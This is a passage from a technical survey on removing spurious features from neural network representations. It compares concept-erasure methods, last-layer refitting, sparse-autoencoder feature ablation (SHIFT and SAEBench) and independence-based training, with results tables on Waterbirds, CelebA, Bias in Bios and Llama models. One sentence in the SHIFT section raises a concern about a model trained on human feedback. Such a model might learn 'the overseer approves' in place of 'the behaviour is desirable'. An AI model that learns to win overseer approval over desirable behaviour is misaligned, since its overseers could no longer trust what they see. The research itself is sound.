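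The test gives the four groups equal weight, however rare they are. Suppose a coordinate encodes the background perfectly and the training data have the 95-to-5 skew. In an ordinary average, the coordinate predicts the background with 100% accuracy and the bird with 95%, so it is hard to tell which of the two it encodes. With equal weights, the accuracies are 100% and 50%. Equal weighting therefore makes the test more sensitive, but it also makes the result depend heavily on a few rare images.

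Holstege and colleagues compared the methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and a version of MultiNLI in which two exclamation marks at the end of the second sentence served as the spurious attribute. These are the worst-group accuracies when attribute and target matched in 90% of the training data:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.4% | 55.3% | 49.7% |
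| INLP | 71.8% | 57.4% | 48.1% |
| LEACE | 61.1% | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| JSE | 87.8% | 74.4% | 63.4% |

On Waterbirds, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) did worse than no deletion at all. The accuracy of each group shows why:

| Group | Ordinary training | LEACE | JSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land (common) | 98.4% | 61.1% | 91.9% |
| Landbird on water (rare) | 77.5% | 91.1% | 89.6% |
| Waterbird on land (rare) | 72.9% | 95.4% | 89.6% |
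| Waterbird on water (common) | 92.0% | 78.6% | 88.8% |

After LEACE, the classifier does worst on the combinations that were most common in training. The mathematical analysis predicted this reversal for skewed data. INLP and LEACE show the same pattern on CelebA. With JSE, the classifier's scores on all four Waterbirds groups are within about three points of each other.

LEACE did better than JSE on MultiNLI. Holstege and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning the language model BERT made the two features overlap, which would violate JSE's assumption that they are perpendicular. When the features were 75 degrees apart in artificial data, JSE did slightly worse than when they were perpendicular, but still better than the other deletion methods.

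More training data does not necessarily help the older methods. On artificial data, INLP became less accurate as the training set grew, because its probe detected the target's relation to the attribute more reliably and INLP therefore removed more of the target. JSE instead had trouble when the sample was small and the correlation strong, because there were too few examples that went against the correlation for it to separate the features.

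### SPLICE on biographies, toxic comments and Llama

SPLICE deletes the same directions as LEACE but keeps the covariance between the representation and the target. In their 2025 experiments, Holstege and colleagues compared it with LEACE and spectral attribute removal (SAL). The first task was to predict whether a person is a professor from a short biography in the Bias in Bios dataset, after removing information about gender. They fine-tuned BERT on 75,000 biographies, applied each projection to its last layer, and refitted a logistic regression with a penalty on the squared weights. The second task was to detect toxic comments in English, German and French after removing information about the language.

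The training sets differed in how strongly profession was correlated with gender, or toxicity with language. This was done by varying the share of professors who were men, or the share of English comments that were toxic. The test sets had no such correlation. As the correlation in the training set grew stronger, SPLICE increasingly outperformed LEACE and SAL in average and worst-group accuracy. When profession and gender agreed in 90% of training examples, LEACE kept only 7% of the squared length of the covariance between the representation and profession, and SAL kept 0.1%.

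This advantage depends on the penalty, as expected for methods that delete the same directions. It disappeared when Holstege and colleagues made the penalty weak enough, and also on the full dataset with 28 professions, where the link with gender may be weaker. There, accuracy after refitting was between 81.5% and 81.6% with every method and without deletion. The gap between men and women in how often the classifier identified their profession fell only from 14.2 points to about 13, even though no linear probe could still predict gender across the dataset.

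The choice of projection matters more for a language model because its readout is harder to refit. Holstege and colleagues gave Llama models prompts such as "the plumber wanted that" and measured the odds of "he" against "she" as the next word. Each profession had a stereotype score (high for plumber, low for nurse) and a factual score (high for waiter, low for waitress). They removed the stereotype score from the last layer, then regressed the log odds on both scores, using professions held out when fitting the projection.

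In Llama 2 7B, raising the stereotype score by one unit originally multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.59. This fell to 0.80 with SAL, 0.85 with LEACE and 0.79 with SPLICE. A value of 1 would mean no effect, so each method slightly reversed the stereotype. The results for the other two models were similar. The multipliers for the factual score differed much more:

| Model | Original | SAL | LEACE | SPLICE |
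|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.20 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

SPLICE gave the highest factual multiplier in all three models, which is useful if the aim is a model that relies on facts. But in both Llama 2 models it strengthened the factual effect by more than half, while LEACE stayed closer to the original behaviour. Applying SPLICE to the last nine layers of Llama 2 7B raised the multiplier to 78.17. Preserving a covariance within the representation therefore doesn't guarantee that the later computation responds to it as before.

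In a second language task, Llama models had to identify which of two people a pronoun referred to. SPLICE beat the other projections in two of the three models. Its accuracy fell as Holstege and colleagues applied it to more layers.

### Refitting on balanced data

If the network has learned both features and only its last layer weights them badly, one can refit that layer without deleting anything. Kirichenko and colleagues call this deep feature reweighting. They train the network normally, then replace its last layer with a logistic regression fitted to held-out data containing equal numbers of examples from each group. To balance the groups, they keep every example from the smallest group and sample the same number from each of the others. They use a penalty that tends to set most weights to zero, and average the weights over ten such samples.

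The table compares this with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), a method from Sagawa and colleagues that trains the whole network with extra weight on the groups with the highest loss. CivilComments is a dataset of online comments where the target is toxicity and the spurious attributes are mentions of groups such as women or Muslims.

| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, refitted | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ordinary | Average, refitted |
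|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Refitting one layer gives roughly the same worst-group accuracy as retraining the whole network, but it lowers average accuracy on data like the training set by one to five points. A follow-up paper, *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022), reported that features from ordinary training were highly competitive with those from group DRO on several datasets. This suggests that much of the benefit of the specialised methods comes from the readout.

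Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, also tried the method on medical data. They concluded that it can raise worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

A simple model shows how this could happen. Let

$$z=y\,u+c\,v+\text{noise},$$

where $u$ is the bird's direction, $v$ is the background's, and the noise has variance 1 in every direction. In balanced data, $y$ and $c$ are independent, and the least-squares readout is proportional to $(I+vv^\top)^{-1}u$. Its weight on the background is

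$$\langle w,v\rangle=\frac{\langle u,v\rangle}{1+\|v\|^2},$$

which is zero only if the two directions are perpendicular. Balancing removes the incentive to use the background as a clue, but the readout still tolerates some influence from it in exchange for a stronger signal from the bird.

Take $u=(1,0)$ and $v=(0.6,0.8)$. The balanced readout is 90.5% accurate when bird and background match and 72.9% when they don't. Deleting $v$ before refitting gives 78.8% in both cases. Deletion raises worst-group accuracy by six points and lowers the average on balanced data by three. It also protects against backgrounds more pronounced than any in the training set, because the readout no longer responds to movement along $v$.

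### Does deletion add anything?

In principle, then, deletion can help even when balanced data exist. The comparison by Holstege and colleagues suggests that the benefit is small in practice, at least when deletion replaces reweighting instead of supplementing it. They applied JSE and several reweighting methods to the last layers of the same networks, with these worst-group accuracies:

| Dataset and share of matching examples | JSE | Refitting with balanced sampling | Refitting on an equal-sized subset |
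|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 90% | 87.8% | 87.6% | 78.3% |
| Waterbirds, 95% | 83.3% | 86.4% | 75.4% |
| CelebA, 90% | 74.4% | 77.9% | 75.5% |
| CelebA, 95% | 71.1% | 76.2% | 74.6% |
| MultiNLI, 90% | 63.4% | 68.8% | 65.1% |

Balanced sampling reweights the data by drawing the rare groups more often, but still uses all of it. It matched JSE in one row and beat it in the other four, though each figure averages only five runs and some of the differences are within the noise. Reweighting is also simpler than JSE and makes no assumption about angles. JSE did outperform reweighting on artificial data, where Holstege and colleagues changed the relation between the target and the spurious feature itself, not just the mix of labels.

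These accuracies are lower than those Kirichenko and colleagues reported, but the experiments differ in several ways. The choice of data for refitting may be one reason for the gap, since they found that held-out examples work significantly better than reused training examples.

The methods also require different labels:

| Method | Attribute labels | Target labels beyond ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
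| INLP, SAL, LEACE | On the examples used to estimate the directions | None |
| SPLICE | On the examples used to estimate the directions | For the covariance, possibly on different examples |
| JSE | On the estimation and validation examples | On the same examples, with all four groups present |
| Refitting on balanced data | On a small held-out set | On the same held-out set, with all four groups present |
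| Group DRO | On all training and validation examples | On the validation examples |

The differences are smaller than they look, because choosing the strength of a penalty usually takes extra labels. In the SPLICE experiments, for example, Holstege and colleagues chose it by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which requires both labels for every example. Kirichenko and colleagues say that nearly all methods in this field tune on such a set, and argue that anyone who has one should also fit the readout to it. They also describe a later method by Qiu and colleagues (2023) that needs no balanced set and instead gives more weight to held-out examples on which the original network has a high loss.

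Deletion has a clearer advantage when attribute labels are scarce. It needs those labels only to find the directions to remove, so the target classifier can then be fitted to the whole training set, whereas reweighting can use only the examples that have both labels. Holstege and colleagues tested this with 1,500, 1,000 and 500 attribute labels. On Waterbirds, JSE had slightly better worst-group accuracy than balanced sampling with 1,000 and 500 labels. On CelebA, reweighting was better with 1,500 and 1,000, and JSE was better with 500, although the results varied a lot between runs.

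If the rare combinations of bird and background are missing altogether, neither JSE nor reweighting can work, and LEACE would remove information about the bird along with the background. The background direction must then be estimated from other data, such as landscapes without birds or the 64 birds that Fel and colleagues showed on both backgrounds.

Someone who can make such images could also refit the readout on them. Kirichenko and colleagues did this with images of objects pasted onto random backgrounds, which reduced an ImageNet model's reliance on the background. But they had up to 45,000 composite images. With a few dozen pairs, estimating one direction is probably easier than fitting a whole classifier.

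## Ablation experiments with sparse features judged irrelevant

The deletion methods in the previous section need labels for the spurious attribute, and they struggle when that attribute always matches the target. But someone who could see that one direction responds to lakes and another to beaks would know which to delete, even if every waterbird in the data were on water. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method based on this idea called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), in which a person inspects the features a classifier uses and removes those they judge irrelevant to the task.

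### How SHIFT works

SHIFT needs candidate directions that nobody had to name in advance, and the feature directions $d_i$ of a sparse autoencoder can serve as these. The autoencoder computes the activations from a representation $z$ as $f=\max(0,\,Wz+b)$. If $\hat z$ is the resulting approximation of $z$, training minimises

$$\|z-\hat z\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i ,$$

where the second term keeps the activations sparse. This requires no labels. The hope is that each feature will correspond to something a person can recognise.

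The method then has four steps:

1. Estimate how much the classifier's loss on its training data would change if each feature's activation were zero, using a gradient approximation, and keep the features with the largest effects.
2. Have a person look at the texts that activate each of these features most strongly, and at the tokens whose probabilities change most without it, and decide whether the feature is relevant to the task.
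3. Set the activations of the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the original training data.

The first step finds directions that the classifier uses. The second relies on a person's understanding of the task instead of evidence about stability, which would require other environments.

Ablating a feature subtracts $f_id_i$ from $z$, whereas projecting out $d_i$ removes the entire component of $z$ along $d_i$. In the first section's example, with $z=(2,1)$ and $d_i=(0.6,0.8)$, projection gave $(0.8,-0.6)$. If the autoencoder computes an activation of 1.5, ablation gives $(1.1,-0.2)$, and if the feature is inactive, ablation changes nothing. Ablation can therefore be more selective than projection, but it removes a property completely only if the feature is active whenever the property is present. Ablation also leaves the approximation error $z-\hat z$ in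 the representation, along with any spurious information it contains. This error accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in Marks and colleagues' autoencoders.

### Professors and nurses

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on the Bias in Bios dataset. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The classifier was a linear readout on Pythia-70M, a small language model. SHIFT's first step left 67 features. The researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promote female-associated words in biographies of women.

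The experiments compare SHIFT with several alternatives. In concept bottleneck probing, the classifier's only inputs are a representation's similarities to each of a list of concept vectors. Two other methods use the labels in the balanced set, one to pick the 55 features with the largest effect on predicting gender and the other to pick the 55 such neurons. Gender accuracy is how often the prediction matches the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female, so the ideal is 50%.

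| Method | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Ablating 55 neurons chosen with labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Ablating 55 features chosen with labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
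| Training on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT with retraining almost matches a classifier trained on balanced data. We can also work out what it costs. For male professors and female nurses, a prediction is right about both attributes or wrong about both, while for everyone else it is right about exactly one. If $a$ is the accuracy on the first half of the test set and $p$ is the profession accuracy on the second half, then

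$$\text{profession accuracy}=\frac{a+p}{2},\qquad \text{gender accuracy}=\frac{a+1-p}{2}.$$

For the original classifier this gives $a=99.3\%$ and $p=24.5\%$, so when gender and profession conflicted, its predictions matched gender about three quarters of the time. SHIFT with retraining gives $a=95.1\%$ and $p=91.1\%$. If these figures stay fixed, the edited classifier is more accurate overall when more than about 6% of biographies go against the training pattern.

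Because the training labels still matched gender perfectly, the classifier could have relearned during retraining any gender information that the ablation had missed. Instead, gender accuracy fell slightly, which suggests that little easily usable gender information remained.

Choosing features by hand gave the same average accuracy as choosing them with labels, and a worst-group accuracy 13 points higher. This may be because some features with a large effect on gender predictions also help identify the profession, and a person can keep those. Marks and colleagues also tried to apply SHIFT to neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of the neurons.

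### How much of the result depends on single words

Biographies are full of words like "she" and "his", so gender is an unusually visible spurious feature. The embedding layer, the first step of a language model, gives each token a vector that does not depend on the surrounding words, so features found there can respond only to individual tokens. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment without retraining and varied where they ablated features.

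| Where they ablated features | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 59% |
| Embedding and layers 0–4 | 88% |
| Embedding only | 86% |
| Layers 0–4 only | 84% |
| Layers 3–4 only | 81% |
| Layer 4 only, with one newer autoencoder | 90% |

Ablating only at the embedding yields 27 of the 29 points gained by ablating everywhere. The original 55 features show the same pattern. Ten of them belong to the embedding, and ablating just those ten gives an accuracy of 85.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%. Ablating the other 45 gives 84% and 58.5%.

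The task can also be done without an autoencoder, by deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies and then training a linear classifier on the same male professors and female nurses. With representations from layer 1 of Pythia-70M, this classifier has an accuracy of 93.7% and a worst-group accuracy of 89.2%, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. With representations from layer 4, the layer used in the SHIFT experiment, its accuracy is only 86.5%.

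The experiment therefore doesn't show that SHIFT can remove a spurious feature that a short list of words could not remove. An advantage of SHIFT is that nobody needs to suspect gender beforehand, but anyone who read a few of these biographies would probably notice the pattern. Marks and colleagues had harder cases in mind, such as a language model trained on human feedback, where "the overseer approves" and "the behaviour is desirable" may predict the training labels equally well. No single word distinguishes the two, so the relevant features would have to come from later layers.

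The last row of the table is somewhat encouraging, because a single TopK autoencoder, which keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations, beat the 16 older autoencoders of the original set-up. But a feature in layer 4 may just carry forward the fact that "she" appeared earlier, so this result shows only that better dictionaries help with the same easy task.

### Replacing the human judge

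Inspecting 67 features by hand is feasible, but inspecting thousands is not. Karvonen and colleagues therefore gave the job to a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each feature, the model saw the five texts that activated it most, out of 10,000 samples of web text, and the five tokens it promoted most. It then rated the feature's relation to each concept from 0 to 4. (In the next section, a method for chest X-rays chooses spurious features automatically.)

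The model often gave a rating of 0 to features that were related to the concept, so the researchers counted any rating above 0 as related. After they refined its instructions using 60 hand-labelled examples, its agreement with human ratings, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. If two raters would agree half the time by chance, these values mean agreement on 72% and 79% of features. The model is reliable enough to reduce the work, but it would make many mistakes if it were used alone to decide which features to delete.

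Their experiments also illustrate that the features do not determine which attribute is spurious. In Pythia-70M, the classifier for professors and nurses relied somewhat more on gender than on profession. In the larger Gemma-2-2B, a classifier trained on the same kind of data relied mainly on profession, with 86% accuracy for profession and 64% for gender. Karvonen and colleagues therefore reversed the task and ablated the profession features. Gender accuracy rose to 83%, and profession accuracy fell to 65%. The training batch size also changed how much the classifier relied on each attribute. The same procedure can thus remove either attribute, and choosing which one to remove requires a description of the intended task.

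### From SHIFT to a benchmark for autoencoders

If the aim is to compare autoencoders rather than to repair a classifier, one can leave out the judge and use labels for the spurious attribute. Karvonen and colleagues train a probe with weights $w$ for that attribute and score each feature by

$$I_i=\langle d_i,w\rangle\,\big(\bar f_i^{\,+}-\bar f_i^{\,-}\big),$$

where $\bar f_i^{\,+}$ and $\bar f_i^{\,-}$ are its average activations with and without the attribute. A feature that is equally active in both cases scores zero, even if its direction is close to the probe's. They ablate the $N$ features with the largest scores in absolute value and compute

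$$S=\frac{A_{\text{ablated}}-A_{\text{original}}}{A_{\text{balanced}}-A_{\text{original}}},$$

where each $A$ is an accuracy on balanced data and $A_{\text{balanced}}$ belongs to a classifier trained on the intended target. A score of 1 means that ablation closes the whole gap. The original SHIFT experiment, without retraining, would score $(88.5-61.9)/(93.0-61.9)=0.86$.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) made this test one of the eight measures in their benchmark suite, *SAEBench*, and called it "spurious correlation removal". They trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven types. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn small dictionaries of general features nested inside larger ones, did best on this test in Gemma-2-2B, with a lead of 30–40% on this and a related measure. Most other types got worse as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, even when the researchers ablated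 more features to compensate. The lead did not appear in the smaller Pythia-160M, perhaps because small models represent professions and gender less robustly.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) casts doubt on the test itself. Chanin, who had also worked on SAEBench, trained 35 autoencoders on artificial representations built from 16,384 known feature directions. He could therefore measure how closely each autoencoder's dictionary matched the true directions and compare this with its benchmark score.

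| Features ablated | Rank correlation between score and true quality |
|---|---|
| 10 | +0.65 |
| 50 | −0.31 |
| 100 | −0.15 |
| 500 | −0.64 |

With 50 or more ablated features, better dictionaries tended to score lower. Even with 10, a perfect dictionary made of true directions ranked below 11 of the 35 trained ones. One reason may be that the number of ablated features was fixed. If a perfect dictionary represents the spurious attribute with a single feature, ablating 10 or 500 also removes unrelated features.

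The test also gave strange results on a real language model, Gemma-2-2B. When Chanin ablated 500 features, the score fell as the autoencoders trained, as if training made them worse. With 10 features, it fell for two of the four autoencoders in one comparison. He recommends not using the test. The exact correlations in the artificial version are uncertain because each run used only 9 to 12 pairs of attributes, and the correlation for 10 ablations ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 across variants of the artificial data. A test this sensitive to details is weak evidence for any ranking. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues mostly report results for 20 ablations, which falls between the settings that gave a positive correlation and those that gave a negative one, so the lead of Matryoshka autoencoders on this measure may not mean that their features are cleaner.

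### Sparse-feature probes under distribution shift

One can also build a new classifier from a few sparse features instead of removing features from an existing one. If the features correspond to real concepts, the classifier might be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this with Gemma-2-9B in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* For each task, they selected the features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. The baseline was a logistic regression on the full representation.

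The distribution-shift experiment used eight tasks with 300 altered test examples each. Three tasks changed the language, three altered the spelling of names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and two used harder versions of standard tests of grammar and logical entailment. Overall, the ordinary logistic regression generalised better than the sparse-feature probes.

Kantamneni and colleagues considered two explanations, one of which was that the probes had included spurious features. To test this, they took the eight best features for a task, had one language model describe them and another rank the descriptions by relevance, then refitted the probe with fewer features. This method is close to SHIFT with retraining and an automatic judge. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised AUROC by 0.024 for detecting the phrase "living room" and by 0.052 for entailment. These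 gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the shift.

The other explanation was that the relevant features failed to generalise. For "living room", the judge had correctly ranked a feature for mentions of living rooms first and one for scientific equipment last. The living room feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French ones, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

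Examining sparse features did reveal one unexpected shortcut. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, a feature that responded mainly to punctuation separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.82. The AI-written texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. The sparse feature was convenient but not necessary for finding this shortcut, since Kantamneni and colleagues could also find it by running the ordinary logistic regression over 2.8 million tokens of other text and checking where it responded most strongly.

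Later work has not overturned the negative result. In his 2026 audit, Chanin found that a probing test based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets was the most reliable of those he examined, but that test does not involve distribution shift. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) also found poor probing performance on artificial data built so that every feature is a direction. Nonlinear features in language models therefore can't fully explain the poor performance.

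### Missing features and mistaken judgements

SHIFT can fail because the dictionary has no clean feature for the spurious attribute, or because the judge makes the wrong decision about a feature that exists.

Training for sparsity can cause the first problem. If one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal", the autoencoder can activate one feature on pigs instead of two by learning a feature for pigs and another for all mammals except pigs. This effect is called feature absorption. Karvonen and colleagues describe how it can make a feature for words starting with S activate on 95% of such words but not on an arbitrary 5%. If a feature for female words failed to activate on "actress" in the same way, ablating it would leave the classifier sensitive to that word. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with many specific ones. Each may have too small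 an effect to pass the first step of SHIFT, even if their combined effect is large.

When a judge misclassifies a feature, the cause is often a wrong description. One feature in Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatically generated description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A judge relying on that description would probably delete the best feature for the task. Such errors arise partly because judges usually see only a feature's strongest activations, which may not be typical.

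Judging a feature by its meaning alone misses suppressors, even when the description of the feature is correct. In the earlier example, the classifier needs a measurement of the light to interpret a bird's brightness. A person might reasonably say that the light has nothing to do with the type of bird, but deleting the measurement would make the classifier much less accurate, even after retraining.

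If labels for the spurious attribute are available, selecting features from the same dictionary with those labels helps show whether a failure comes from the judge or the dictionary. The judge is at fault if only the label-based selection works, and the dictionary is the more likely cause if neither selection does. In the Bias in Bios experiment, the human selection worked at least as well as the label-based one, so human judgement was probably not the main limitation.

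But this check requires the labels that SHIFT is designed to do without. An easier test, which needs no labels, is to change the suspected attribute by hand, for example by replacing "she" with "he" throughout a biography, and see whether the prediction changes. This only works for attributes that someone has already thought of and knows how to edit.

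## Training experiments: teaching a network not to rely on a direction

Deleting a direction doesn't change the encoder, the layers that compute the representation. Changing the training instead can teach the encoder to represent the bird without mixing in the background. But the direction we want the classifier to ignore can then move as the encoder changes.

### Data in which someone set a variable

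Suppose a photographer flips a coin to decide whether to photograph each bird on land or on water. The background then carries no information about the type of bird, even if waterbirds usually live on water. Setting a variable from outside like this is called an intervention. If $A$ influences $B$ in ordinary (observational) data, setting $B$ at random makes the two independent.

*Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) uses this independence as a training signal. Its networks compute one representation, $F_A$, to predict $A$ and another, $F_B$, to predict $B$. If $F_A$ and $F_B$ depend on each other in the interventional data, at least one of them contains information about the wrong variable, or both respond to the same noise.

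They first used an artificial dataset called Windmill to study how this dependence relates to accuracy. Each example is a point on the blades of a windmill, where $A$ determines the blade and $B$ the distance from the centre. In the observational data $A$ and $B$ are always equal, and the distance is easier to read than the blade. A network trained on 39,600 observational and 400 interventional points predicted $A$ with 99.97% accuracy on new observational data but only 58.6% on interventional data, where always guessing the more common value would give about 60%.

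To measure dependence, they compute a table $K_A$ of similarities between the $F_A$ vectors of every pair of examples, and a table $K_B$ for $F_B$. The measure is

$$D(F_A,F_B)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(K_AHK_BH)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(K_AHK_AH)\;\mathrm{tr}(K_BHK_BH)}},$$

where the matrix $H$ subtracts averages. It is high when examples with similar $F_A$ also tend to have similar $F_B$, and unlike a covariance it also detects nonlinear relations. Across networks with one to six hidden layers, its rank correlation with the relative loss of accuracy on interventional data was 0.81. Every network that lost a lot of accuracy had strongly dependent representations, but some networks with strongly dependent representations lost little.

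### When independence gives the right features

A linear model shows why ordinary training fails even when it includes interventional data. Suppose the network observes

$$X_A=A+U_A,\qquad X_B=B+U_B,$$

where $A$ and the noise terms have mean zero and variance 1. In the observational data $B=A$, and in a share $\beta$ of the data $B$ is an independent draw with variance 1. The least-squares predictor of $A$ then gives $X_B$ the weight

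$$\frac{1-\beta}{4-(1-\beta)^2},$$

which is zero only if all the data are interventional.

| Predictor of $A$ | Mean squared error, observational | Mean squared error, interventional |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares, $\beta=0.01$ | 0.333 | 0.768 |
| Least squares, $\beta=0.5$ | 0.396 | 0.538 |
| Best predictor using only $X_A$ | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Now require $F_A$ and $F_B$ to be uncorrelated in the interventional data. Computing $F_A$ from $X_A$ and $F_B$ from $X_B$ satisfies this, but so does the reverse, with $A$ predicted from $X_B$ and $B$ from $X_A$. The training error has to decide between them. For the general model, with $B=kA$ in the observational data and $X_A=aA+U_A$, Sreekumar and Boddeti prove that the correct assignment has the lower training error if

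$$\beta\ge 1-\frac1{|k|}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \beta\ge\min\left(\frac{\sigma_A^2}{2\sigma_{B'}^2+\sigma_A^2},\;\frac{\sigma_{U_A}^2}{a^2k^2\sigma_A^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma_{B'}^2$ is the variance of $B$ under intervention.

In the example, these conditions require one third of the data to be interventional, but they are sufficient but not necessary conditions. Calculated directly, the correct assignment's error is lower by $2\beta-\beta^2$, so any interventional share $\beta$ above zero is enough if there is plenty of data. At $\beta=0$ the two assignments tie, for the same reason that labels alone cannot separate bird from background when the two always match.

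The theorem compares only these two assignments, although mixtures can also be uncorrelated. In the example, $X_A+\tfrac12X_B$ and $X_B-\tfrac12X_A$ have zero covariance under intervention. Such mixtures contain information about both variables, although Sreekumar and Boddeti dismiss them as trivial. Because the example is symmetric, the correct assignment still has the lowest training error, but the theorem does not establish this in general.

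### RepLIn

Their training method, RepLIn, minimises

$$L_{\text{pred}}+\lambda_{\text{dep}}\,D(F_A^{\text{int}},F_B^{\text{int}})+\lambda_{\text{self}}\,L_{\text{self}} .$$

The first term is the usual prediction loss. The second penalises dependence between the representations, but only on interventional examples, because $A$ and $B$ are related in observational data and accurate representations of them must be too. The third rewards dependence between each representation and its own label. Without it, the network could lower the second term by filling the representations with irrelevant information.

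These are the accuracies for predicting $A$ on interventional Windmill data. Balanced sampling draws observational and interventional examples equally often, and RepLIn uses it here too.

| Interventional share of training data | Ordinary training | Balanced sampling | Group DRO | RepLIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76.9% | 73.7% | 80.1% | 88.5% |
| 10% | 62.8% | 73.6% | 80.4% | 87.9% |
| 5% | 59.5% | 71.0% | 77.4% | 86.4% |
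| 1% | 60.2% | 70.2% | 71.9% | 78.4% |

RepLIn performs clearly best, and its accuracy on observational data stays above 95%. However, it used two-dimensional representations while the ordinary networks used one-dimensional ones, so some of the gain may come from the architecture.

The results on real images and text are much weaker. One task was to predict whether a celebrity is smiling, and Sreekumar and Boddeti selected the images so that gender depended on smiling in the observational part. The other was to predict whether a comment is toxic, and toxicity always matched the label "female" in the observational part. Both tasks used features from a pretrained network, with only a few small layers trained on top.

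| Task and interventional share | Observational accuracy, balanced sampling | Observational accuracy, RepLIn | Interventional accuracy, balanced sampling | Interventional accuracy, RepLIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, 50% | 91.4% | 86.0% | 81.1% | 82.0% |
| Smiling, 5% | 91.8% | 89.8% | 73.4% | 75.8% |
| Toxicity, 50% | 81.3% | 79.3% | 74.5% | 75.3% |
| Toxicity, 5% | 80.0% | 77.8% | 71.8% | 71.7% |

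Sreekumar and Boddeti emphasise the relative drop from observational to interventional accuracy. With 50% interventional training data, RepLIn reduces this drop for smiling from 11.3% to 4.7%, but about 86% of the reduction comes from lower accuracy on observational data. A classifier that guesses at random would have no drop. If the accuracies in the table stay fixed, RepLIn gives higher overall accuracy on the smiling task only when more than about 86% of new images resemble the interventional data. With 5% interventional training data, the threshold is about 46%.

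Independence also doesn't guarantee a good predictor. In another linear simulation, Sreekumar and Boddeti tried 27,748 combinations of the two penalty weights. In one comparison, a thousandfold increase in $\lambda_{\text{dep}}$ lowered the interventional error only from 1.89 to 1.76. The best combination gave an error of 0.4, compared with 0.25 for an ideal robust model. To apply RepLIn, users must also know which variable someone set and which variables influence it, and have labels for all of them.

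### Penalising the effect of a direction

Fel and colleagues take a more direct approach, which they call reliance shaping. They estimate the background direction $v$ and add a penalty on its effect to the training loss:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\mathbb E\big[\nu(z)^2\big].$$

With $s$ as the classifier's score and $\tilde z$ as the representation of another, randomly chosen image, three of their seven forms are:

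| Form | Effect $\nu(z)$ |
|---|---|
| Gradient | $\langle\nabla s(z),v\rangle$ |
| Deletion | $s(z)-s\big(z-\langle z,v\rangle v\big)$ |
| Shuffle | $s\big(z+(\langle\tilde z,v\rangle-\langle z,v\rangle)v\big)-s(z)$ |

The training experiments use the slope, ablation and interchange from the intervention experiments to train the network instead of to test it. The gradient penalty takes two backward passes, one to compute the slope of the score and one to compute how the weights affect that slope. *From Hope to Safety* (2023) had already used such a penalty to correct trained image models.

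Unlike deletion, a penalty can reduce reliance on a feature without eliminating it. In the sign-reversal model, where $z_1$ is the core coordinate and $z_2$ the spurious one, the least-squares readout weights them 1 to 4. Adding a penalty of $\lambda$ times the squared weight on $z_2$ gives

$$w_2=\frac{0.5}{0.75+\lambda},\qquad w_1=\frac{1-w_2}{2}.$$

With $\lambda=1.2$, the weights are in the ratio 1 to 0.7, the compromise that beat both keeping and deleting $z_2$ at the break-even point. As $\lambda$ grows, the result approaches that of deleting $z_2$. We would get the same weights by leaving the loss unchanged and adding random noise of variance $\lambda$ to $z_2$ during training, which makes $z_2$ a less reliable clue.

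The penalty's strength matters here because ignoring $z_2$ worsens the fit to the training data. Fel and colleagues prove that if a linear readout can fit the training data equally well without using $v$, all seven forms lead to the same solutions for any positive $\lambda$. The penalty then only determines which of the equally good fits training selects.

### Waterbirds without counterexamples

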